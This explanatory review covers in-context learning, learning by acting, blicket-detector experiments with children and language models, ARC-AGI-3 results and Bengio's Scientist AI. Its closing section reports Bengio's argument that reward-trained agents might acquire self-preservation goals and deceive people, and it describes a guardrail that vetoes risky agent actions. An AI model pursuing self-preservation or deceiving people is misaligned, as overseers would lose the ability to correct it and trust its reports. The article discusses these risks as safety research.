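### Where the account stops holding

The demonstration used small networks and simple regression, and the match with gradient descent was less close when the layers included the usual softmax. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) found several mismatches when they tested the account on LLaMA-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights that Meta had trained on ordinary text.

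Von Oswald and colleagues had trained their networks only on regression problems in the same format as the test, but text from the internet has no fixed format. The weights they derived by hand are also mostly zeros. In a model the size of LLaMA, more than 99.99% of the weights that produce the queries and keys would have to be zero, and LLaMA has far fewer zeros.

The order of the examples is a more direct test. Gradient descent on a batch adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference. But when Shen and colleagues put the same eight examples into LLaMA's prompt in ten different orders, its predictions varied a good deal, and more than those of a model fine-tuned on the examples one at a time, a form of gradient descent in which order matters.

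Shen and colleagues also compared the prompted model with the same model fine-tuned on the same examples. The ten most probable next tokens overlapped less between these models than between two prompts that differed only in the order of the examples. On a news-classification task, fine-tuning on eight examples gave 42% accuracy. Fine-tuning needed 512 examples to reach 69%, roughly what the prompt achieved with only a few.

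The researchers concluded that the equivalence between learning from a prompt and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis. Their results make it unlikely that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the whole model. The results are weaker evidence against the idea that a prompt causes gradient descent on a small model encoded within the weights, because the researchers could test only a few of the places where that model might be.

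### Copying and guessing the task

Another account centres on induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and copy what came after it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) illustrates them with the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next letter is C. In a small transformer this takes two layers:

1. A head in the first layer adds to each letter a record of the letter before it, so the C now carries the information "comes after B".
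2. The sequence ends in B, so the induction head in the second layer forms a query that matches whatever came after B. It finds the C and makes C the likely next letter.

Induction heads appear abruptly during training, at the same time as in-context learning sharply improves. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which removing the strongest induction heads made language models significantly worse at learning from examples. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found these heads in all eight small models it examined, but other parts mattered as much. In one model, removing the strongest head lowered the score for copying from the prompt by 1.41, while removing the feed-forward block in the same layer, which processes each word separately, lowered it by 2.16.

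Exact copying can't fully explain this either, since neither "house" nor "maison" appears earlier in the French prompt. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) shows that the same circuit can also use partial matches, much as older language models combined statistics from longer and shorter stretches of text. This makes induction heads more flexible, but the French vocabulary still has to come from the weights.

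A third account treats in-context learning as implicit Bayesian inference. According to *Context-Adaptive Inference* (2026), the model acquires a broad set of expectations during training and uses the examples as evidence to update them. If a prompt reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo", the task could be to name either the capital or the largest city. Adding "Australia → Canberra" rules out the largest city, which is Sydney. Three examples are enough because the model learned both tasks during training and only has to identify which one the prompt requires.

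These accounts can be compatible because they describe different levels of analysis in Marr's sense. Bayesian inference specifies the problem, gradient descent is a procedure that may solve it, and induction heads are part of the network. Von Oswald and colleagues suggest that induction heads may be a special case of gradient descent in the prompt. None of these accounts explains why training on text should produce the ability at all.

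### The training data that produce it

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) looked for the source of in-context learning in the training data. Natural text has features that engineers usually remove from their datasets. Words come in bursts, so a rare name that has appeared once on a page will probably appear there again. A few words are very common and many are rare. A word's meaning can change with its context.

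The team could control these features by using images instead of text. They used handwritten characters from many alphabets, about 1,600 classes in all, and gave each class a numerical label that normally stayed the same throughout training. Each training sequence showed eight characters with their labels and then a ninth character to label. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight came from the same class as the ninth, so the network could either look up the label in the sequence or remember it from earlier training.

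Two tests separated these strategies. To test in-context learning, the team used characters from classes that were not in the training data and labelled them 0 or 1 at random, so that only the examples in the sequence could help. To test learning in the weights, they used characters from the training classes and left the correct class out of the examples.

The more bursty the training data were, the better the networks learned from context and the less they stored in their weights. Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 and then to 12,800 had the same effect, since each class became rarer. Giving a class several possible labels and making the characters within a class look more varied also helped. These changes pushed the networks towards using the context by making memorising harder.

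Language models do both, because they know that Paris is the capital of France and can also pick up a new word from a prompt. The team got both abilities in one network by making some classes much more common than others, with

P(class) ∝ 1 / rank^α

At α = 1, the most common class appears ten times as often as the tenth most common. At α = 0, all classes were equally common, and the network learned only from context. With a high α, it mainly memorised the common classes, but near α = 1 it memorised them and could still learn new classes from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also follow this formula, with α close to 1.

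Architecture also mattered. Two kinds of recurrent network, with as many weights and layers as the transformer, never did better than chance at in-context learning on the same data, whatever settings the team tried. A recurrent network did learn to learn in the slot-machine experiment, but there every training task required that ability. Transformers seem to develop it with much less pressure from the training tasks, perhaps because attention gives them direct access to any earlier item.

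### An ability that can fade

Chan and colleagues noticed that some networks shifted from in-context learning towards memorising as training went on. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, found that this was common on data of this kind. In-context learning appeared and then disappeared while the training loss kept falling, so someone monitoring only the loss would have missed the change.

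*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) studied what replaced in-context learning in a two-layer transformer. Suppose one character has the label 24 in training and another has the label 25. The team swapped the two labels in the sequence and asked for the label of the first character. Early in training the network answered 25, following the sequence, but later it answered 24. It still depended on the sequence, though, and did little better than chance when the right label did not appear there. Its weights determined which label belonged to the character, and it found and copied that label from the sequence.

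Both strategies used the same attention heads in the second layer, which hardly changed after they formed. In the first layer, the heads stopped attending to the previous item and attended to their own position instead. This also helps explain why in-context learning appears even though the network eventually abandons it. As the later strategy slowly develops, it builds parts that in-context learning can use sooner. In-context learning became permanent when the character at the end of the sequence was exactly the same image as the matching example.

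Whether in-context learning fades during training depends on the task. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found fading even in networks that never form induction heads, so changes in those heads can't be the general cause. In *An evolutionary perspective on modes of learning in Transformers* (2025), networks that had to learn sine waves relied on their weights at first and on the context later. One explanation for fading, which *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reviews, is that context gives better answers for rare classes until the network has seen enough of them to memorise them. If so, language models may keep learning from context because ordinary text keeps supplying rare words and names. This is a guess based on small networks, but it fits the result with uneven class frequencies.

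### Learning an invented language

In 1988 the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that neural networks were the wrong kind of model for the mind. Anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and they said networks could not explain this property, called systematicity. Lake and Baroni (2023) tried to answer them in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* with a transformer trained to learn from examples.

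They first tested people on an invented language whose words stand for rows of coloured circles. The colour words are simple. For example, "dax" means red, "wif" means green and "lug" means blue. Three other words act on their neighbours:

- "fep" repeats the colour before it three times, so "dax fep" means red red red.
- "blicket" puts the colour before it on both sides of the colour after it, so "wif blicket dax" means green red green.
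- "kiki" swaps what comes before and after it, so "dax kiki lug" means blue red.

The 25 participants saw 14 instructions with their answers, then had to answer 10 new ones. One instruction, "wif blicket dax kiki lug", means blue green red green. The participants did not know the rules, and one colour word appeared only by itself in the examples. The examples stayed on the screen, so the test did not depend on memory.

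Lake and Baroni then used a method they call meta-learning for compositionality to train a standard transformer with about 1.4 million weights. Each of 100,000 training episodes had its own randomly generated language, with four colour words and three words that act on others. The network received all the examples and a new instruction as one input and had to produce the corresponding circles. Because the meanings changed between episodes, the network had to work them out from the examples instead of memorising them. Its weights were frozen during the test, so it learned the new language entirely in context.

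| | People | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 80.7% | 82.4% |
| Correct when the answer was longer than any in the examples | 72.5% | 77.8% |
| Errors that gave one circle for each word | 24.4% | 56.3% |
| Errors with "kiki" that kept the original order | 23.3% | 13.8% |

The transformer's figures come from the best of ten training runs, with answers sampled in proportion to the probabilities it gave them. When that network always gave its most probable answer, all its answers were correct, and the average accuracy over all ten runs was 92.9%. It also tended to make more errors on the instructions that people found harder, with a correlation of 0.79.

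During training, Lake and Baroni replaced some of the correct answers with typical human mistakes, at about the rate people made them. The network learned to make such mistakes, so its human-like overall error rate is not an independent prediction. Its mix of errors still differed from people's.

The method also worked on two existing benchmarks. In SCAN, a model turns commands such as "walk twice" into sequences of actions, and in COGS it turns English sentences into logical formulas. The baseline for both was the same kind of transformer without meta-learning.

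| Test | Error, ordinary training | Error, meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, using a new verb ("jump") in longer commands | 99.27% | 0.22% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13% | 0.04% |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100% | 0.06% |
| COGS, new words and word combinations | 6.08% | 0.87% |

The meta-learned network had a 100% error rate on SCAN tests that required longer action sequences than those in training, and on COGS tests with three types of new and more complex sentence structure. In its meta-training on these benchmarks, the meanings of words had been swapped, but new lengths or structures had never been introduced. Lake and Baroni concluded that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, even if the instructions are new, and fails when the episode is of a new kind. The networks trained on linked slot machines had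 a similar limit.

They also gave the invented language to GPT-4 as a text prompt. It got 58% right when the examples were ordered from short to long, and 14% when they were in random order. Language models have improved so much since 2023 that these scores don't show how well current models would do.

### Does this answer Fodor and Pylyshyn?

Two groups of critics re-examined the trained networks and found them less systematic than the headline results implied. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, checked the 200 episodes that Lake and Baroni had held out for validation. For 179 of them, training had already included the same combination of rules under different names, so the network might have recognised the combination instead of working it out. When the team ran every episode ten times, the three worst episodes had success rates of 41%, 52% and 54%. In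 the worst one, the network treated a word that means "twice" as if it meant "thrice".

In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) tested the network that Lake and Baroni had called perfectly systematic. They generated 100 new instructions in the test language and tried each with every assignment of words to colours. The network was always right on only 51, always wrong on 25, and inconsistent on the other 24.

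One failure involved instructions like "dax blicket zup kiki zup fep", where "zup" is the colour word that the examples show only by itself. If "zup" means yellow, the answer is yellow yellow yellow red yellow red. The network got this pattern right for 46% of the colour assignments, although it could handle a nearly identical instruction that began with "zup" instead of "dax". Its accuracy was 62% when the isolated colour was green and 16% when it was yellow, but the colour should not have mattered if the network had learned the rule. Shuffling the examples raised overall accuracy to 64%, but accuracy for yellow was still well below that for the other colours.

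The network also failed on any rule that repeated a colour once or nine times, because its training had included only rules that produced two to eight circles. It could not copy the answer even when one of the examples contained it. Goodale and Mascarenhas then trained new networks without four-circle rules, and these could not reliably learn to repeat a colour four times, although their training included rules for three and five circles.

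Lake and Baroni had already conceded that their method would not cover kinds of rule the network had not practised, so the failure at nine is no surprise. The failures on new instructions in the test language are more damaging, because the network had supposedly mastered that language. But nobody has tested people on these instructions. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better. That seems likely, although people got about a fifth of the original instructions wrong.

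Fodor and Pylyshyn's other objection would remain even if the network never made a mistake. They accepted that a network could behave systematically, but asked for an explanation of why human minds always do. For example, a network could store the four sentences of a tiny language, "Ann sees Ann", "Ann sees Bill", "Bill sees Ann" and "Bill sees Bill", as a list and answer perfectly. But the list would not explain why everyone who knows three of the sentences also knows the fourth. A system that builds sentences from the parts "Ann", "Bill" and "sees" does explain it, because any such system that can produce three of the sentences can also produce the fourth.

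Lake and Baroni's work suggests instead that people are systematic because they have practised. They point out that children are not born able to combine meanings as adults do, and that they get better at learning words as they grow. They also accept that no child practises on 100,000 artificial grammars. The explanation would need evidence that ordinary childhood experience provides enough practice, which their experiment was not designed to collect.

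Others think the original argument is now much weaker. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that modern networks combine familiar parts about as well as people do on the same tests. Symbols would then usefully describe what the mind computes, and neural networks would describe how the brain approximates it. However, these networks learned from data that symbolic systems had produced, which may be where they got the ability. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* found that large language models and a small network with suitable meta-training generalise compositionally in context, even on a task where learning through the weights fails.

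*The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) examines the internal representations, which is closer to what Fodor and Pylyshyn wanted to know. It tests whether a network's activity can be rebuilt from separate vectors for each item and its role, such as "Ann" and "the one who sees". The rebuilt activity closely matched the original for a variety of networks on fully systematic tasks. Those networks seem to build something like symbols without anyone programming them in. Most everyday language mixes rules with exceptions, and how networks represent that mixture is still poorly understood.

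### After the prompt ends

A model loses what it learns in context when the prompt ends, because its weights have not changed. In a new conversation, it has to read the manual again. Chan and colleagues compared the context to the hippocampus, which holds recent experience, and the weights to the neocortex, which learns slowly. The comparison is imperfect because the brain gradually moves some recent memories into long-term storage and a language model does not.

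In *Nested Learning*, a paper from Google, Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025) compare this to anterograde amnesia, in which a person keeps old memories but cannot form new long-term ones. The model similarly has what it learned in training and whatever is in the current prompt, but nothing from in between. Further training on new material is expensive and can overwrite older knowledge, and other remedies rely on an external store of information.

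Their proposal borrows the idea that the brain works at several speeds. Brain waves range from fast gamma waves (30–150 cycles a second), which researchers mainly associate with the senses, to slow delta and theta waves (0.5–8 cycles), which they associate with learning and strengthening memories. In their description, a transformer has only the two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token, and the feed-forward blocks, which hold long-term knowledge, never change after training.

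Behrouz and colleagues replace those blocks with a continuum memory system, a set of memories that update at different rates. One might change every few tokens, another every few hundred, and another much less often. The fast memories adapt quickly but soon lose their contents, while the slow ones keep theirs for longer. If a fast memory loses something, the model may recover part of it from a slower one. The team combines this system with a component that learns how to update itself, and calls the result HOPE. They report promising results on tasks such as learning a new language, answering questions about new documents and finding information in long texts.

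HOPE borrows only loosely from the brain. The frequency of a brain wave is the rhythm at which groups of neurons are active, whereas the rates in HOPE determine how often stored numbers change. The brain also seems to consolidate memories in two ways, quickly after an experience and later by replaying it, largely during sleep, and HOPE copies only the quick one. Because HOPE also adds the self-updating component, a better score for the whole system would not show that the different speeds were responsible. Testing their effect would require an ablation that gives every memory the same speed and changes nothing else.

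## Children's experiments and learning by acting

In-context learning usually relies on examples that someone else has chosen. Many psychologists and some AI researchers think a learner should find its own by acting on the world and seeing what happens. This is the idea behind agency as a learning mechanism.

Acting can produce more informative data. Someone who moves a bulb to another lamp learns whether the bulb or the lamp is broken, which they couldn't have learned by looking at the dark lamp. A stronger claim is that a learner learns more from the same data if its own actions produced them.

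### Kittens on a carousel

In 1963 the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein tested the stronger claim on ten pairs of kittens, most of which they had raised in the dark. They put each pair into a small carousel with patterned walls for three hours a day. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other around in a basket. Both saw much the same scene, but only the walking kitten's view changed with its own steps.

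The walking kittens learned to put out their paws as they approached a surface and to avoid what looked like a steep drop under a sheet of glass. The carried kittens did neither reliably, but they caught up after two days of moving freely in the light. Boredom may explain part of the difference, since Richard Walk and colleagues later found that kittens that couldn't walk around also learned to avoid the drop if they had something interesting to watch, such as moving toy cars.

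Georg Ostrovski and colleagues at DeepMind repeated the experiment with machines in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). One network learned to play Atari games by trial and error, while a second learned from the first one's recorded play. The second network usually did far worse, although both trained on the same data.

Suppose a network estimates that jumping is worth 10 points when it is worth 1. If it controls the game, it will jump, collect 1 point and correct the estimate. If it only learns from recordings of another player, it may keep the error for a long time, because that player may rarely jump. Acting therefore exposes the learner's own mistakes, a benefit that doesn't depend on biology.

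### The blicket detector

In 2000 the developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up when certain objects are on it. The experimenter calls those objects blickets, and the child has to find out which ones they are.

Suppose there are three objects, A, B and C, and two of them are blickets. Either one blicket is enough to light the box, or it takes both. That leaves six possible explanations, and each predicts a different set of results:

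| Blickets | Rule | A and B together | A alone | B alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | One is enough | On | On | On |
| A, C | One is enough | On | On | Off |
| B, C | One is enough | On | Off | On |
| A, B | Both needed | On | Off | Off |
| A, C | Both needed | Off | Off | Off |
| B, C | Both needed | Off | Off | Off |

Putting all three objects on the box lights it under every explanation, so this test is useless. If A and B light it together, four explanations remain. Somebody who only ever saw A and B go on together could watch all day and get no further. Testing each object alone separates the rules, because a single object never lights the box when both blickets are needed. If A fails alone and B fails alone, only the fourth row fits. (If A and B fail even together, the box needs two blickets, and a test of A with C will identify them.)

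Researchers measure the value of a test by how many explanations it eliminates:

information gained = log₂(explanations before / explanations after)

Going from six explanations to four gives 0.58 bits, and each of the next two tests halves the number and gives 1 bit.

### Children and ideal experimenters

In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (2022), Kosoy, Liu and colleagues gave 85 four- and five-year-olds a virtual version of this problem. Each child first watched demonstrations with two other boxes. Some children saw that one box needed a single blicket and the other needed two, while the rest saw demonstrations that left the rules unclear. The children then got a new box and three new objects, and could experiment as long as they liked.

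On average, the children lit the box within 12 to 24 seconds but played for about three minutes. A system rewarded only for the light would have no reason to continue. As Kosoy and colleagues point out, its best strategy would be to put every object on the box every time, which would always earn the reward but teach it nothing about blickets.

The team compared the children with two calculated strategies. One always picked the most informative next test and needed 4.0 tests on average, while the other planned the whole sequence and needed 3.5. Children who had seen both rules tried about 5.4 different combinations, and 71% of them gathered enough evidence to settle the question, compared with 32% of children who had seen unclear demonstrations.

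By this measure the children were inefficient, but they may have been testing more than the two rules. Kosoy and colleagues favour this explanation over random error. About two thirds of the children tried the same objects in a different order, and about 18% checked whether the empty box would light up. Many also repeated tests, which makes sense if a box might be unreliable. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred the children's hypotheses from individual sequences of play, and children who had seen both rules tried different orders as often as the others.

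These ideal strategies were calculated, but *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, a second paper from 2022, gave the task to machines that had to learn it. As Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) summarize the results in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, agents trained by reinforcement learning or by imitation mastered the rules they had trained on but failed on new arrangements. GPT-3 and PaLM, language models of the time, could not work out the rules from written observations.

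### Choosing a test or watching one

Earlier studies found that adults tend to assume one blicket is enough, while young children more readily accept the rule that two are needed. The adults in those studies had only watched tests that the experimenter chose. Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, checked whether adults would do better if they ran the tests themselves.

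They used four objects and 306 adults in three equal groups. One group experimented freely. Each person in the second group watched the recorded tests of someone in the first, much as the carried kitten saw what the walking kitten saw. People in the third group proposed tests of their own, but received the results of somebody else's. When the box needed two blickets, the groups did as follows:

| | Identified the blickets | Chose the right rule |
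|---|---|---|
| Ran their own tests | 69% | 82% |
| Watched another person's tests | 45% | 69% |
| Proposed tests, but got another person's results | 12% | 57% |

Watchers had the same evidence as the people they watched, so the 24-point gap must come from how people used it. The most likely reason is the one that applied to the Atari networks. People run tests that address their own current guess, and those tests may not settle someone else's doubts. The bottom row is harder to interpret, because results may be confusing when the test was meant to answer someone else's question. With only two rules to choose from, 57% is close to guessing.

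### Language models as experimenters

GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (*Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, 2025) turned the blicket detector into a text game for language models. The models usually found the blickets when one was enough to activate the detector, but often failed when both were needed, especially with eight objects instead of four. The second rule was not inherently harder, because an ideal strategy solved both versions perfectly in a similar number of actions. Given a record of the ideal strategy's tests, all the models did better on the second rule but most still made mistakes, so they were poor both at choosing tests and at drawing conclusions from them.

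When the evidence was unclear, most models also answered more like adults than like four-year-olds, perhaps because adults wrote most of the text the models learned from. The team significantly reduced the bias by having a model list several different hypotheses, treat them as equally likely, and choose tests that would eliminate as many as possible.

Samiei and colleagues gave six models the same task as their adults. These are the percentages that got both the blickets and the rule right:

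| | One blicket is enough | Both needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who ran their own tests | 94% | 67% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |

The researchers conclude that even strong models generally do worse than the top human performers when both blickets are needed. But they define top performers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them. GPT-5 did much better than the average adult. When it succeeded on the harder rule, it used about ten tests, compared with about eleven for the adults who succeeded.

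The ordinary task no longer separates strong models. Alderete and colleagues report that agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every problem of both kinds, with or without extra help. The team therefore changed the rule partway through without warning. The plain agent was right in 96 of 110 runs. In 12 runs it stopped just after the change, before it could have seen any sign of it. It was right in 79 of the 81 runs in which it saw at least one result under the new rule.

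This is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that current agents can't revise their ideas about which rules are possible. The extra help did matter when the new rule required three objects at once. The plain agent got 80% of the eligible runs right, while one with a prescribed exploration plan and a monitor for rule changes got 100%. On a box that worked only 70% of the time, all versions of the agent scored between 73% and 77%. The children's habit of repeating tests would be useful on that kind of box.

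### Rewards for curiosity

*Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) contrasts two motives for acting. Reinforcement learning tries to maximise rewards from outside, while causal learning tries to find out how the world works. Engineers have tried to bring the second motive into reinforcement learning by paying the agent for surprise:

curiosity reward = (what the agent predicted − what it observed)²

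In 2017 Deepak Pathak and colleagues used a reward of this kind in the game Super Mario Bros. Their agent got through more than 30% of the first level without any points for it, because standing still soon became more predictable than moving into new parts of the level.

The method fails when something is unpredictable and there is nothing to learn about it. Suppose a room has a light switch and a television that shows a black or white screen at random. Let black and off be 0, and white and on be 1. An agent that knows nothing predicts 0.5 for both the light and the television, so each gives a reward of 0.25. Once the agent learns how the switch works, the light's reward drops to 0, but the television's stays at 0.25, so the agent keeps watching television. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television with a remote control into a simulated maze, and their curious agents learned to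 find the way out much more slowly.

One solution is to reward progress, the drop in error, instead of the error itself. The agent then gets a total reward of 0.25 from the lamp and none from the television. But progress is hard to measure in a complicated world, and an agent may give up on a skill that takes a long time to show any improvement.

Agents are also commonly rewarded for reaching situations they have not seen before. In the blicket game, GX-Chen and colleagues found that the information a model gained predicted its accuracy better than the number of different situations it visited. Rewarding information gain directly avoids the television problem, since random pictures rule out no explanations, but somebody first has to list the possible explanations. Kosoy and colleagues point out that nobody knows what should be on that list outside a simple game, and the children seemed to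 use a longer list than the researchers did.

### Systems A, B and M

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, March 2026) proposed a three-part design that would combine learning by observing with learning by acting.

System A learns by observing. Between the ages of six and twelve months, babies get better at hearing the sounds of their own language and worse at hearing those of other languages, just from listening. A language model trained to predict text also learns this way. System A works well with large amounts of data, but it has no way to select the data it needs next, and it has trouble distinguishing causes from coincidences.

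System B learns by acting, as babies do when learning to walk, and its machine counterpart is reinforcement learning. It can discover new solutions but usually needs an enormous number of attempts. System A can reduce that number by predicting what an action will do and supplying curiosity rewards. System B can in turn collect better data for System A, for example by turning the head towards something puzzling.

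System M would monitor a few internal signals, such as uncertainty, prediction error and energy level, and use them to switch between watching, acting, planning and replaying memories. A toddler makes a similar switch when she bangs a new toy on the floor, then watches how another child uses it. In current AI, engineers make these decisions by choosing the data and the order of the training stages.

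Each part needs the others before it can learn anything useful, so the proposal adds an outer process modelled on evolution. A set of numbers φ plays the role of the genes:

(A₀, B₀, M) = Init(φ)

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

The first line creates a newborn system from φ. The second describes its life, during which A and B change through experience and M stays fixed. The outer process scores the whole life and adjusts φ to improve the next generation's score. The slot-machine experiments had the same two loops, but here the inner loop is a lifetime. Learning φ therefore takes a lot of data, because each life gives the outer loop only one data point. A million lives with a million observations each would take a trillion observations.

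Dupoux and colleagues call the design a blueprint and think fully autonomous learners are probably decades away. They report no experiments, so they have not shown whether a separate System M would beat a single network that learned when to explore. They also acknowledge that a fixed System M may seem extreme, since people learn new ways of learning at school.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games released in March 2026, tests some of the same abilities. It was made by ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests for AI. The games have no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it in few moves. People can solve all the games, but the leading AI systems scored below 1% in March.

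By September the results had changed. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's own. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. With the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI's also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compresses long histories. With its reasoning setting turned off, the model still scored 96.7% with OpenAI's harness, but 35.2% with the standard one.

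ARC Prize also tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level. In the run that ARC Prize analysed, Astra used fewer actions than that median on 96% of the levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had originally set a stricter standard, the second-best person on each level, but its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this standard depended too much on luck.

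In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) points out the gap between Astra's two scores. NVIDIA (2026) likewise reported that Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30% to 100% in a fuller agent system. The harness clearly matters, but OpenAI's version adds memory, not knowledge of the games. People also remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so the higher score seems a fairer comparison with people than the lower one, which measures how well the model writes notes.

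The newest results came out on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3 with its developer's harness, and that the winner of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, whose entries are open source and run offline, scored 72.56%. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reports that users still complain about the model's failures in other work.

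GPT-6 Astra also wrote itself a compact description of each game, recording the objects, rules and planned moves in a private shorthand. In a version of the test where it could run code, it built a maze solver for one game, added guards and moving patrols, and wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. This is a world model in the ordinary sense, and nobody had built a separate module for it. Marcus, who has long argued that AI needs symbolic world models, felt vindicated but stressed in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, so they contain nothing like the random television.

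### Do deployed models learn?

Dupoux and colleagues claim that AI models "learn essentially nothing" once deployed. This is accurate if learning means changing the weights, but hard to defend as a description of behaviour, because a model that learned nothing could not have worked out the rules of unfamiliar games in fewer moves than most people.

Memory greatly affected the performance of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the model's score tripled once the harness kept its previous reasoning and compressed long conversations. With these settings, it solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The improvement implies that the model could learn from what it remembered.

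Dupoux and colleagues anticipate part of this reply. They list many methods that let a system adapt while in use and call them "minor variations over an overall rigid system", compared with a child who learns a whole language. The comparison has some force, because what a model learns in context during one game is lost in the next unless something stores it, and saved notes don't make the underlying network more skilful. The ARC-AGI-3 games are much too short to test the claim well. A better test would leave an agent in one job for months and check whether it improves as a new employee does.

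### A neuroscientific case for action and memory

*Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (Rao, Sathish and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models lack three things that brains have, including a close tie between prediction and action. The paper starts from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from the errors. Language models also learn by prediction, but they can write that an avocado is soft without ever having pressed one. In the brain, motor regions send copies of their commands to other areas, which can then anticipate what the movement will feel like. Recordings from mice show that upcoming movements influence almost all of the cortex, including areas traditionally considered sensory.

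Brains break tasks into reusable parts. A trip to the grocery store includes walking to the car and driving, which are also parts of a trip to work. Rao and colleagues propose networks with several levels, where a higher level sets a goal such as "get to the shop" and a lower level handles the steps. The brain also replays episodes stored in the hippocampus, sometimes in new combinations, which may train the cortex for new situations. Their proposal would let a model choose which experiences to save and learn from them during an offline "sleep" phase.

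They offer these as recommendations and don't test them on a language model. Some of their evidence about the weaknesses of language models quickly became outdated. They cite poor results on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of visual puzzles, but Faisal reports that the winning contest score there rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026. Their argument for memory is now the best supported, because the ARC-AGI-3 scores depended so much on it. But engineers got that gain by keeping more of the model's own record, without copying the hippocampus. The case for a separate controller that sends copies of its commands is weaker, since a machine without one won't necessarily generalise worse just because the brain has one.

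### Agents trained on checkable tasks

Agency did enter language models, mostly through reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check. The method that taught models to reason step by step also works when the steps are actions. In a typical programming task:

1. The model receives a program with a fault.
2. It reads files, edits the code, runs it and reads the error messages, as often as it likes within a limit.
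3. A separate set of tests checks the result, and the model earns a reward if the program passes.
4. Training reinforces the better attempts, as it does with written reasoning.

The model's own edits determine which error messages it receives, so it is learning by acting. Unlike in children's play, somebody else sets the task and the reward comes from outside. Developers' published methods, such as DeepSeek's, reward correct results and don't need a curiosity term.

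On 20 November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on the progress of such agents in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. It uses the time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. METR estimates that the horizon on its largely software tasks currently doubles about every 3.6 months, which would mean roughly tenfold growth in a year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested.

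These figures don't show how much of the progress came from learning by acting, because developers also made the models larger and improved their other training. The clearest evidence comes from tasks where an action has a definite result, as it does with the blicket detector, though METR reports that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio and Goyal had wanted learners to connect words to a world they could act in, but in 2025 Bengio argued against agency. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his co-authors argued that training by reward and by imitating people could give a very capable agent goals that nobody intended, such as preserving itself, and that it might deceive people to pursue them. They proposed a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own. Later that year Bengio founded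 a non-profit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, and an inference machine, which answers questions by weighing those theories. In the blicket problem, four explanations remain after A and B have lit the box together. If they are equally likely, the system should give a 50% chance that A alone will light it, because two of the four predict that it will. It should not answer confidently from a single explanation. It can also calculate which test would be most informative and leave people to decide whether to run it. Choosing tests by information gain thus allows experiments without an agent that wants a particular result.

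The Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for other systems. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause harm, and the action goes ahead only if that probability is low enough.

Critics object that agents are more useful, so companies under competitive pressure will build them anyway. The guardrail partly answers this objection, because a company could keep its agents and add one. But the guardrail would have to predict the consequences of actions by systems that may be more capable than it is, and developers would have to accept its vetoes.

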